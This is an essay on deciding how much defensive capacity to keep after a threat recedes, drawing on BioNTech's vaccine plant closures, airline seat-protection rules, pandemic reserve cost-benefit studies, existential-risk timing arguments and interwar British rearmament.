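# How to divide limited defences when a threat has receded but could return quickly

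## The decision and the quantities it depends on

A receded threat is a danger that now causes little or no harm but is still possible. The people who built defences against it have to decide what to do with them. Health ministries face this decision after an epidemic, and malaria programmes face it once cases have fallen close to zero. Developers of advanced AI face it with monitoring (the review of a system's actions or reasoning by software or people to find dangerous behaviour) and with containment (the limits and emergency steps that keep a system's actions from spreading or continuing). Defences use money and staff even when nothing happens, but some threats return faster than defences can be restored.

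A vaccine plant in Marburg, Germany, is a current case. BioNTech bought it during the Covid-19 pandemic and has made Covid vaccine there since 2021. The site can make enough mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, for up to 3 billion doses a year, according to BioSpace's *BioNTech to close German manufacturing plants after failing to find buyers*. Demand has since collapsed, and BioNTech's American partner Pfizer takes over all production of the vaccine from 2027. In May BioNTech (2026) announced that it would leave Marburg and several other sites, which it expected to be underused or idle within two years. It looked for buyers until the end of September and found none. The last batch is due before the end of 2026, followed by dismantling, according to dpa's *Biontech schließt auch Marburger Werk*.

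The options for the plant were to stand idle with its lines and staff ready, make something else, or close. BioNTech expects all its site closures together to save about €500 million a year once complete in 2029, and plans to spend the money on cancer drugs. Those drugs are the opportunity cost of keeping the plants in reserve, meaning the good the same resources would have done in their best other use.

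Reuters reported in *Regierung sieht Impfstoffversorgung nach BioNTech-Rückzug gesichert* (2026) that the German government saw no danger to the vaccine supply because other manufacturers could fill the gap. Sebastian Dullien, scientific director of the economic research institute IMK, doubted that individual companies' decisions take enough account of what the country needs in a crisis. His doubt is reasonable even if BioNTech has calculated correctly, because the company would pay for the idle plant, while most of the loss from a vaccine shortage would fall on other people.

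Germany pays for a standing reserve, which is capacity kept ready but unused in case the threat returns. Under contracts from 2022, BioNTech and two other contractors keep production lines, raw materials and staff available, according to *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts* by the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the country's vaccine agency. Together they must be able to make 160 million doses of mRNA vaccine a year and 80 million of vector vaccine, which uses a modified virus as its carrier. The mRNA figure is about a twentieth of what the Marburg plant can make, so the reserve a country wants may be far smaller than the capacity a pandemic leaves behind. The federal budget sets aside €336 million for the contracts in 2026 and about €175 million for 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch 7,6 Millionen Dosen Corona-Impfstoff auf Lager*. If the closures leave BioNTech unable to meet its contract, the health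 ministry will have to look at the consequences. The European Union has a similar scheme, under which its health and digital agency, HaDEA (2023), signed up four contractors with a combined capacity of 325 million doses a year.

### The timing rule

Whether a reserve is worth its fee depends on the fee, the harm at stake, and three other quantities. The return rate is the expected number of times per year that the threat comes back. Warning time is the time between the first sign that somebody acts on and the start of serious harm. Rebuild time is how long the defender needs to restore a defence after releasing it or letting it run down.

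Suppose the threat returns and the defender holds no reserve. Rebuilding starts at the first sign that somebody acts on. Serious harm starts when the warning time runs out, and it continues until the defence is back. It therefore lasts for the rebuild time minus the warning time. Multiplying those days by the harm per day gives the cost of one return, and multiplying again by the return rate gives the expected loss in an average year:

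*yearly loss = return rate × harm per day × (rebuild time − warning time)*

The bracketed term counts as zero whenever the warning time is longer than the rebuild time. A reserve is worth keeping if the loss it prevents exceeds its upkeep and opportunity cost combined. The harm per day should include only the harm that this reserve would prevent. If Pfizer's plants could make up most of a shortfall, the daily harm from lacking the Marburg plant is small, even in a severe pandemic.

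In an invented example of the rule, a threat returns once in twenty years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year. Rebuilding defences takes 180 days, the warning comes 30 days ahead, and the harm is $20 million a day until rebuilding is finished. Each return therefore causes 150 days of harm, or $3 billion, and the expected loss is $150 million a year. A reserve that prevented all of this harm would be worth up to $150 million a year. In most years it would prevent nothing, as critics could correctly point out at each budget review.

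In this example, each day cut from the gap, through faster rebuilding or earlier warning, reduces the expected loss by $1 million a year. With 90 days of warning, the expected loss falls to $90 million a year. With 180 days, it is zero, and an idle reserve no longer has any benefit. Warning time can also be negative. If nobody acts until 20 days after serious harm has begun, the warning time is minus 20 days, the gap is 200 days and the expected loss is $200 million a year.

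A rebuild time of 180 days is close to what BioNTech achieved at its Marburg plant. The company signed the purchase on 17 September 2020 (BioNTech 2020) and announced on 26 March 2021, 190 days later, that the European regulator had approved production there (BioNTech 2021). It expected the first deliveries in the second half of April. But BioNTech had taken over a working plant with about 300 staff and much of the equipment in place, and its vaccine was already in late-stage trials. Bringing a dismantled plant to the same point would presumably take longer.

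When the price of a defence is known, the rule also gives the amount of harm it must prevent to be worth buying. At a return rate of 0.05, Germany's €336 million for 2026 is well spent if the contracts would prevent more than about €6.7 billion of harm per pandemic.

### Capacity that can come back in time

Besides being kept idle or closed, capacity can be recallable, meaning that it is in use elsewhere but its owner can bring it back before serious harm begins. In the example, staff and equipment that could return within 30 days would prevent the whole loss without standing idle. If they needed 45 days, harm would last 15 days each time the threat returned, and the expected loss would be $15 million a year, a tenth of the loss with no reserve.

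The saving can be large. Suppose the capacity does $50 million worth of good a year in its other use. Keeping it idle loses that amount every year. If it is instead put to the other use and recalled for a full year each time the threat returns, once in twenty years, the average loss is $2.5 million a year. However, the other use must be one that can stop at short notice, so a line that makes medicine for patients in the middle of treatment is a poor candidate.

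Moderna's plant at Harwell in Oxfordshire is close to this arrangement. Moderna says the plant can make 100 million doses a year normally and up to 250 million in a pandemic. Whether all of that counts as recallable depends on how many weeks the switch takes and where the extra staff and materials come from.

Supply-chain engineers make nearly the same comparison. According to MIT News, a model from David Simchi-Levi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compares time-to-recover, which is how long a site needs to return to full function, with time-to-survive, which is the longest the chain can keep matching supply to demand after a disruption. Supply Chain Dive reports that in a robust chain time-to-survive exceeds time-to-recover at every site, and that a very long time-to-survive suggests the company can cut its stock. The timing rule does the same subtraction and assigns a loss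 to any shortfall.

Stockpiles and warning time can partly substitute for each other. A stockpile that lasts 60 days gives defenders as much time to respond as 60 more days of warning, provided it fits the threat that arrives. Germany's central store still held 7.6 million doses of BioNTech's vaccine in June 2026, dpa-AFX reported, but they target one Covid variant and would probably provide little extra time against a different virus.

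### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a defence as absent until the last day of rebuilding and complete from then on, but most defences come back in parts. If the defence in the example recovered steadily from nothing to full strength over the 180 days, and each part stopped its share of the harm, a return of the threat would cause the equivalent of 62.5 full days of harm instead of 150. The expected loss would then be $62.5 million a year, making the case for an idle reserve less than half as strong.

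Exponential growth has the opposite effect. Suppose harm starts at $1 million a day and doubles every 15 days. Over a gap of 150 days it adds up to about $22 billion. Half of that falls in the last 15 days, so closing the gap 15 days sooner would shorten it by a tenth but halve the harm. For this reason, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, recommends early detection for such threats, along with continuously maintained response capacity and contingency plans that are ready to carry out at once. The paper also notes that a threat that grows fast enough leaves little opportunity for any response.

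The formula does not work for irreversible harm. A yearly average is useful only if the defender survives the bad year and collects the savings of the quiet ones. If a returning threat could destroy something permanently, the decision should depend on the chance that this happens before the defence is restored, which a price per day barely measures.

The expected loss rises in proportion to the threat's return rate, so a defender can use the average of the possible rates even though nobody knows the rate of a rare threat precisely. One who thinks 0.01 and 0.09 equally likely should expect to lose $150 million a year, the same as one who is sure of 0.05. Uncertainty about the warning time matters more. Suppose rebuilding takes 180 days and the warning is equally likely to be 120 or 240 days. The average warning is just long enough to rebuild, but the short warnings leave a gap of 60 days that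 the long ones don't offset. The expected loss is $30 million a year, whereas a calculation from the average warning would give zero.

When probabilities are missing, planners can start with the consequences of a disruption. Simchi-Levi and colleagues did this at the car maker Ford, as described in *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*. They first worked out what a disruption would do to operations and only then asked how likely it was. They chose this order because managers tend to distrust or disregard precise probabilities for rare events, according to earlier research cited in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*. Applied to a reserve, this approach gives a break-even rate. If the reserve costs $60 million a year and each return of the threat without it costs $3 billion, the reserve is worth its cost when the threat returns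 more often than once in fifty years. Judging whether the threat will return more often than that is still hard, but it is easier than estimating the rate itself.

The rule also assumes that the defender's choice does not affect the return rate. This is wrong if the threat is an adversary who can choose when to return, or if only the defence was suppressing it.

### Prevention, response and resilience

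So far we have treated the defence as a single thing that is either present or absent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide it into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes one that has started less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in human extinction. The division is also useful for smaller dangers if we replace "global" and "extinction" with whatever counts as spreading and as ruin in that case.

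A threat has to get through every layer of defence to cause the worst outcome, so the probability of that outcome is the chance of getting past prevention, times the chance of then getting past response, times the chance of then getting past resilience. With chances of 10, 20 and 25 per cent, the product is 0.5 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves the product, and halving all of them cuts it to an eighth. If a defender makes small cuts to every layer after a threat has receded, and each layer becomes twice as likely to fail, the probability rises eightfold, to 4 per cent, even if no single cut looked reckless.

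Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a defender should look for the layer whose chance of failure can be halved most cheaply. This is usually not a layer that almost always fails. Once a large asteroid has struck, for instance, hardly anything can keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food for afterwards. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, a defender with a large enough budget does best to spread it over all of them, because the cheap improvements in each run out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation ignores interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow both the spread and the research on a treatment.

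The timing rule is also a product, and each layer of defence roughly corresponds to one of its factors. Prevention lowers the return rate, response shortens the gap between warning and rebuilt defence, and resilience lowers the harm per day. Response has an advantage here because the gap is the rebuild time minus the warning time, so cutting the rebuild time by a given percentage cuts the gap by a larger one. In the example, halving the rebuild time from 180 days to 90 shrinks the gap from 150 days to 60 and cuts the loss by 60 per cent.

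Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies the layers to AI and compares them in turn to rules that make a fire unlikely, alarms and extinguishers, and an evacuation plan. The charity counts shutdown mechanisms and containment plans as resilience. In the original scheme, many of these would belong to response, because they are meant to stop a dangerous system before the damage becomes global.

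A defender whose threat has receded has three broad options. The first is to hold capacity in reserve, because a threat that returns before defences are rebuilt can do damage in the meantime. Economists have a rule for how many units to protect and a calculation for vaccines that support this option. The second is to release the capacity and rebuild on warning, because present needs are certain and the threat may stay away for decades. The third is to keep a small core that can expand, because a few trained people and working production lines may shorten the rebuild enough to justify their cost.

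## The case for holding capacity in reserve

Airlines worked out the basic argument for a reserve in the 1970s, when deciding how many seats to hold for passengers who book late. A held seat, like an idle vaccine plant, could be earning money now, and the customer who would justify holding it may never come. The resulting rule also specifies how large the reserve should be, which a general appeal to caution does not.

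### How many units to protect

In the early 1970s BOAC, now British Airways, began offering lower fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure. The offer filled seats that would otherwise have flown empty, but it left fewer seats for passengers who booked late and paid full fare. McGill and van Ryzin explain in *Revenue Management* that BOAC could not hold back a fixed percentage of seats on every flight, because booking habits varied too much with the fare, the season and even the time of day. In 1972 Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed that the airline sell a seat at a discount only if the discount fare was more than it could expect to earn by holding the seat for a full-fare passenger.

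Banerjee, in *Capacity-based Revenue Management*, derives the rule by following a single seat. Suppose *y* seats remain and a customer asks for one at the low fare. Selling it brings in the low fare for certain. Refusing brings in the high fare instead, but only if at least *y* full-fare passengers turn up later, because with fewer than that the last seat stays empty. If *D* is the number of full-fare passengers who will want a seat, the airline should refuse as long as

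*P(D ≥ y) × high fare > low fare*

The chance that *D* reaches *y* falls as *y* grows, so the airline can check the seats in order and stop protecting them at the first one that fails the test. A defender following Littlewood's rule would hold the nth unit in reserve as long as its value in an emergency, multiplied by the chance that the emergency requires at least n units, exceeds its value in ordinary use.

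Suppose an ambulance service also drives patients to planned appointments. A vehicle does 1 unit of good per shift on planned journeys and 20 units in a major emergency. Each shift has a 30 per cent chance of an emergency that needs at least one extra vehicle, a 10 per cent chance of one that needs at least two, and a 3 per cent chance of one that needs at least three. The first vehicle held back is then worth 20 × 0.30 = 6 units, the second 2 and the third 0.6. Only the third is worth less than the 1 unit it would do on planned journeys, so the service should hold back two.

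Neither of these two vehicles goes out in 70 per cent of shifts, and the second stands idle in 90 per cent. But in an average shift the two together do 8 units of good and lose 2 units in missed journeys, a net gain of 6. Adding a third vehicle would cut the net gain to 5.6. Because a reserve vehicle does 20 units of good when it is needed and holding it loses 1 unit, the service should hold every vehicle that has more than a 5 per cent chance of being needed. The last vehicle in a reserve of the right size may therefore stand idle in up to 95 per cent of shifts.

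The test does not depend on the size of the fleet or the demand for planned journeys. A service with thirty ambulances should hold back two, just as a service with ten should, provided both cover the same emergencies. A rule such as "keep 10 per cent free" therefore goes wrong for ambulances for much the same reason as it did at BOAC.

The emergency value must count only the extra good a vehicle does by being ready rather than having to be fetched. Suppose an ambulance on a planned journey could drop off its patient, arrive late at the emergency and still do 15 of the 20 units of good. Holding it idle would then add only 5 units. The first vehicle would still pass the test, at 1.5, but the second would fail, at 0.5, so the service should keep only one in reserve. The timing rule therefore also applies vehicle by vehicle, and less capacity should stand idle when it can return from other work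 faster.

Littlewood's rule suits airlines better than defenders. One of its assumptions, in Banerjee's derivation, is that all the discount customers book before any full-fare passenger does. This fits defenders fairly well, since they have to commit staff and buildings to present needs before anybody knows whether the threat will return. But the rule also maximises the average result, which fits them less well. McGill and van Ryzin justify this aim by noting that airlines make booking decisions millions of times a year, so good and bad luck even out. A health ministry may face a severe pandemic only once in a generation. If it could not bear the bad outcome, it should protect more units than the rule gives.

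The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Even airlines, which have booking records, struggle with rare events. Across a large network, many itineraries sell so seldom that their recorded frequency is close to zero, although together they bring in substantial revenue. McGill and van Ryzin doubt that anyone can predict these itineraries individually, and see no option but to group them. Defenders can group rare threats too. If one laboratory network can respond to a dozen diseases, each of which returns on average once in 200 years, it will face an emergency about once every 17 years.

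### What a reserve of vaccine factories would be worth

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, value a worldwide reserve of vaccine capacity by pooling severe pandemics with smaller epidemics. They start from a record of 476 significant epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have known durations and death tolls. Severe pandemics are too few to give a reliable rate, but the proportions of small and large epidemics have stayed fairly stable over four centuries. They therefore take the proportions from the whole record and the overall rate from the latest 20 years, seven of which had an epidemic large enough to detect. They estimate a chance of about 1 per cent a year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. The estimate excludes anything deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, about 18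 deaths a year per thousand people.

To express severity in dollars, they value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average. They estimate lost output from the relation between death rates and economic losses in five past pandemics, and assume that harm to schooling rises in proportion to lost output. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths.

Glennerster and colleagues propose a programme that would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year in upkeep. It would add enough capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, with the aim of vaccinating 70 per cent of the world's population within six months of need. That is about three courses a year for every person alive. The programme needs so much capacity because manufacturers would have to start production before regulators had approved any vaccine, and many would be making the wrong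 one. Glennerster and colleagues assume that 30 per cent of the capacity would be making a successful vaccine, and that another 40 per cent could switch to one within two to six months. The rest would be useless in that pandemic.

The comparison is with a fairly capable version of rebuilding on warning, in which governments wait for the pandemic and then build as fast as supply chains allow, also without waiting for approval. The reserve would reach the 70 per cent target about seven months sooner. Its expected costs are $35 billion higher and its expected benefits $539 billion higher, for a net gain of $504 billion. These are present values, which count future amounts for less, and they include only the next pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19.

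Littlewood's method of adding one unit at a time also works on these results. A programme half the size, with $30 billion spent at the start, would gain $303 billion over waiting. The second half adds another $201 billion. Expanding to 45 billion courses, with $113 billion spent at the start, adds a further $201 billion but requires almost twice as much extra capacity as the second half did. Returns diminish, but even the last step easily passes the test.

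Glennerster and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, with these effects on the net gain:

| Assumption | Main estimate | Changed to | Net gain (main estimate: $504 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of pandemics | last 20 years | half / double | $293 billion / $749 billion |
| Share of remaining harm that vaccines prevent | 50% | 30% / 70% | $288 billion / $719 billion |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 4% | 6% / 2% | $328 billion / $1,045 billion |
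| Value of a life | $1.3 million | $1 million / $1.6 million | $399 billion / $609 billion |
| Capacity on a successful vaccine at approval | 30% | 20% / 40% | $425 billion / $563 billion |
| Worst pandemic included | 1918 flu | no limit short of extinction | $1,255 billion |

Including the worst pandemics changes the estimate most, though there is no evidence on them in the record. The case for the reserve doesn't depend on them, because the main estimate excludes them. Glennerster and colleagues also found that, for waiting to be the better choice, pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimate, or vaccines would have to prevent only 3 per cent of the remaining harm instead of 50. The losses in output and schooling would justify the programme even without counting deaths.

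A rough calculation suggests the same. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to Covid-19 at $13.8 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $138 billion a year. The programme would cost about $7.4 billion a year in upkeep and 4 per cent interest on the initial $60 billion. It would pay for itself by preventing a little over 5 per cent of the output lost in a pandemic like Covid-19, even without counting the deaths it prevented.

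One weakness of the calculation is its assumption about how fast the world could build capacity without a reserve, which Glennerster and colleagues cap at 4.5 billion courses a year. If manufacturers could expand faster next time because of their experience with Covid-19, the head start from a reserve would be worth less. Another weakness is that a reserve may not work when needed. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to hold capacity ready, but during the Covid-19 pandemic contamination kept it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as agreed.

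Glennerster and colleagues want to encourage contractors to make other vaccines in the reserved plants between pandemics, partly because this would show that the plants still work. They assume that renting the capacity out would recover 70 per cent of its yearly cost. So in the best-known economic case for a reserve, much of the reserved capacity would be in use until a pandemic starts, and would be recalled then.

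### What has happened to the capacity since

Companies have little reason to build or keep such a reserve by themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40 a dose, while the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021, according to an estimate that Glennerster and colleagues cite. Political pressure keeps prices down during a pandemic, and manufacturers paid a fixed price earn the same for a late dose as for an early one. Glennerster and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for capacity instead of ordering doses in advance, because a manufacturer can fill an order and still deliver slowly.

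Countries have a weaker version of the same problem, because a country that builds a reserve competes less for supplies during the pandemic, which helps countries that built nothing. But Glennerster and colleagues find that the United States would gain $61 billion from its own reserve, and Brazil $15 billion, even if no other country built one.

Covid-19 left the world with substantial capacity to make vaccines, though less than the programme requires. At the peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. At that rate, making two doses for 70 per cent of the world's population would take more than a year and a half. By 2023 some owners were closing mRNA plants or converting them to other uses, which Glennerster and colleagues took as a sign that governments had failed to learn from the pandemic.

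The closures have continued. BioNTech plans to close its Marburg plant in early 2028, its Tübingen site a few months earlier and its Idar-Oberstein site at the end of 2028, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Drei deutsche Biontech-Standorte schließen*. BioNTech bought a plant in Singapore in 2022 to make several hundred million doses a year, and one of its executives spoke of rapid responses to pandemic threats in Asia. That plant will close by the end of February 2027, according to BioSpace's *BioNTech Starts Shuttering Singapore mRNA Manufacturing Site Amid Pipeline Pivot*. BioNTech's sales fell from €17.3 billion in 2022 to €2.9 billion in 2025, so it is hard to see how the company could have kept all these plants without public money.

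Public money is shrinking too. In August 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of contracts for mRNA vaccine development. Germany's standby contracts run out between 2027 and 2029, dpa-AFX reported. Paula Piechotta, who handles the budget for the Greens in the German parliament, said other manufacturers had already left the scheme and that it was about to lose its most important one. She wanted the government to check whether the contract could oblige BioNTech to keep production in Germany.

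Older vaccine technologies are only a partial substitute for mRNA. GSK is merging two flu vaccine sites and closing a German plant (Adams, 2026, *GSK makes ‘difficult decision’ to shutter German flu vaccine manufacturing site*). The world still has far more capacity for traditional vaccines than for mRNA, but health authorities may not want to interrupt the supply of childhood vaccines even in a pandemic. Very few of the plants that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines.

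These closures don't prove that any particular plant was worth keeping. According to Reuters, the German health ministry noted that BioNTech had no vaccines relevant to a pandemic in development. But owners are closing plants because they cannot sell what the plants make, and the calculation by Glennerster and colleagues suggests that current sales are a very poor guide to the value of this capacity.

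### Preparing for an early return

So far the chance of needing a reserve has been treated as a single number, but the timing of the emergency also matters. If the threat returns next year, only the defences that exist now will be available, whereas if it stays away for ten years, many people will have had time to prepare.

Suppose a threat has a 5 per cent chance of returning next year, when 10 teams will be ready for it, and a 40 per cent chance of returning later, when 100 teams will be ready. Suppose also that each new team adds less than the one before, with its contribution proportional to one divided by the number of teams. An extra team prepared for the early return is then worth 0.05/10, or 0.005, and one prepared for the late return is worth 0.40/100, or 0.004. The next team therefore adds more if it is prepared for the early return, even though that return is only an eighth as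 likely.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) developed this argument for existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. His main example was artificial intelligence. He distinguished a "soon" case, in which roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, from a "later" case, in which it would arrive in 20 to 70 years. Most people he knew of thought the later case much more likely, so directing safety research there seemed natural.

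He assumed that nobody knew how hard the problem was, even to within a factor of ten. In that situation, he argued, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of success, so one extra unit of work adds a chance proportional to one divided by the total. With *S* for soon and *L* for later, this gives the value of extra work on the two cases as

*v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)*

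Here *p* is the probability of the case, and *n* is how useful work done now is compared with work done just before the deadline, when people can see more clearly what is needed. The total relevant work the problem will have received by the time it needs a solution is *r*. The formula divides by *r* because one more researcher adds less to a problem that already gets a lot of work.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses for the ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for total work. Their product is about 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the more likely one.

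His second model reverses the result. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1 per cent to everything done so far on a problem also leaves it 1 per cent larger at every later date. Under this assumption the deadline no longer matters, because a 1 per cent increase is worth the same whenever it is needed. What counts is how much work, *h*, each problem has received up to now:

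*v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)*

The median guess for the second ratio was 3, meaning that the later case had received three times as much work. The product is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favours the later case by about half.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded only that the two cases were of similar value, with a weak reason to do more for the early one. The guesses were too few and too varied to support much more. There were eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios, and those for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest guess for every term and about 150 with the highest.

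The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends in 2035 and few people who follow AI would still call its arrival by then unlikely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science. His 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He still advises governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks specialists already do this, and some may now be betting on an early arrival rather than hedging against it.

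The structure of the argument is more useful than the numbers, though it doesn't apply to every receded threat. The factor of 10 is based on the assumption that far more people will have worked on the problem if the deadline is late. This was plausible for AI, where interest was growing, but after an epidemic interest usually fades. If no one rebuilds the defences in the meantime, they will be as weak for a late return as for an early one, or weaker. In that case there is no special reason to prepare for an early return, though there may still be an excellent reason to keep the reserve.

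Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to expect that people will prepare too little for early dangers. If a danger really has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, then in most of the 99 cases in 100 where it doesn't, people will later understand the matter better and conclude that the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. The official who paid for idle ambulances has the same difficulty.

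### General capacity or specific defences

Cotton-Barratt was responding in part to an essay by Toby Ord on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. Ord compared planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to make out. Specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger, the wrong part of the right one, or a problem that other people would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that such work was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

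Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord's examples include correcting the direction of a whole effort, training people, and raising money or recruiting colleagues who will recruit others. An hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended building general capacity first and leaving most research on specific risks for the following decades. For a defender whose threat has receded, this would mean keeping skilled people and adaptable equipment, and giving up whatever is useful only against the last emergency.

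The weakness of this advice is that general capacity may come too late. Training a generation of epidemiologists does little against an epidemic next spring. Ord accepted this point in a note added to his essay, where he credits Cotton-Barratt with a major additional reason for early work on specific risks. He writes that such work can have a large effect as a hedge against a danger that comes early.

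The two arguments are fairly compatible when the capacity is general and ready. An mRNA production line can probably switch from one disease to another much faster than older kinds of vaccine plant, so building one is less nearsighted than stockpiling against a single variant. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues would put only a third of capacity into mRNA and the rest into other technologies, since nobody knows which will work against the next virus.

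### Whether a large enough loss justifies any reserve

An obvious objection to this multiplication is that Littlewood's rule will protect a unit however small the chance of needing it, provided its value in an emergency is high enough. Anyone who wanted to keep a programme could therefore justify it by describing a terrible enough disaster. If an ambulance's emergency value were 1,000 instead of 20, the service should hold a vehicle that it expects to need once in 900 shifts. If the disaster would end humanity and prevent all future generations, the emergency value becomes so large that a reserve could absorb the whole budget.

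In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley take this problem seriously, although they favour more spending to prevent catastrophes. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, commonly argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument goes too far, because it would require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and no democratic government could keep up such a policy.

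Shulman and Thornley propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method that US agencies use for road safety or pollution. It values a life by what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, and it leaves out future generations. They apply it to a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

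The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event. Reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

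By the same arithmetic, some proposals are not worth their cost. If the measures reduced the risk by only one in a million, they would be worth about $650 million, and spending $400 billion on them would be indefensible. They would have to reduce it by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries might sensibly share the cost.

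Repeated spending on defence also reduces risk by less each time, because the chances of a threat getting past each layer are multiplied together. In another of their examples, an engineered disease poses a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, which safer research and early detection would each halve. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. A defender who judged each measure as if it were the only one would buy too many.

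This answers the extreme form of the objection, but the result still depends on the 0.1-point figure. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a thousand or more worlds that fit the present evidence and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but we can't check it against historical records because no event has ever killed 5 billion people.

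Their case is stronger for a smaller disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their measures against pandemics would cost. Pandemics of this size have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five. Whether they would is still a matter of judgement, but judging it doesn't require a guess about an unprecedented event. A defender justifying a reserve would do well to start with the worst return of the threat that has actually happened, and to add unprecedented cases only afterwards.

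However, a reserve can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $400 billion saves the equivalent of about 92,000 lives today, or one life for every $4.3 million. They think a better estimate is that the measures reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would lower the cost per life to about $870,000. A health service that could save a life for $100,000 would still have a good claim to the money.

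## The case for releasing capacity and rebuilding on warning

A health service treats patients who are ill now, while a reserve may serve people in twenty years or never. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister, made a similar argument to Parliament in August 1919. He said the government had to pay debt interest and pensions and could not sensibly cut education, so only armaments could yield large savings. According to Duncan Weldon's *The fourth arm of defence*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the First World War had raised government debt from about 25 to about 135 per cent of national income, and interest cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s. That was nearly three times the whole defence budget of 1932-33.

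For more than twelve years, British governments limited their armed forces because they believed they would have time to rebuild them before another great war. They gave up that belief seven and a half years before going to war, and historians still disagree about how much harm the policy did.

### Ready now or able to become ready

The American political scientist Richard Betts analysed this choice after the Cold War, when the United States had to decide what to do with its large forces. *Military Readiness* (Betts, 1995) defines operational readiness as the ability to fight immediately. Structural readiness comes from the number of organised units, which add to military power but need time in a crisis to prepare for combat. The two compete for the same money. Betts's third term, mobilization readiness, refers to the plans and arrangements that shorten the time needed to recreate a large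 force.

Betts, quoted in *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'* (Galvin, 2023), defines a force as structurally ready if it can turn its potential into actual capability in the time between the decision to do so and the fight. The timing rule gives a loss of zero under this same condition. Betts counts this time from the decision, so years of ignored warnings are not included.

Galvin, who teaches at the US Army War College, gives the example of an army that needs ten brigades for its war plans and has fifteen. It can keep ten fully ready and neglect the other five. Or it can keep the ten at 80 per cent, able to deploy in 30 days, and spend the savings on new equipment for the five. Galvin prefers full readiness when war looks likely soon. When it doesn't, the second option will eventually produce the stronger army, as long as 30 days is fast enough.

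Constant readiness also wears forces down. Units that train hard enough to reach their peak use up spare parts, break equipment and tire their people, so the peak doesn't last. Equipment kept past its useful life needs more parts and maintenance every year, which leaves less money to replace it. Betts calls the result "bloc obsolescence".

British air defence between the wars shows that even a well-preserved defence can be worth little. In 1918, fighters could take off when German raiders crossed the coast and still have some hope of catching them. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official war history, explains that by the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast. Fighters now had to take off while the bombers were still out at sea, and nobody could detect them that early. Engineers tried using concrete mirrors, one of them 200 feet long, to collect the sound of engines,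 but the results were disappointing. Even if Britain had completed its air defence plans of the 1920s, it would not have been safe, because it needed radar, which did not exist when those plans were made.

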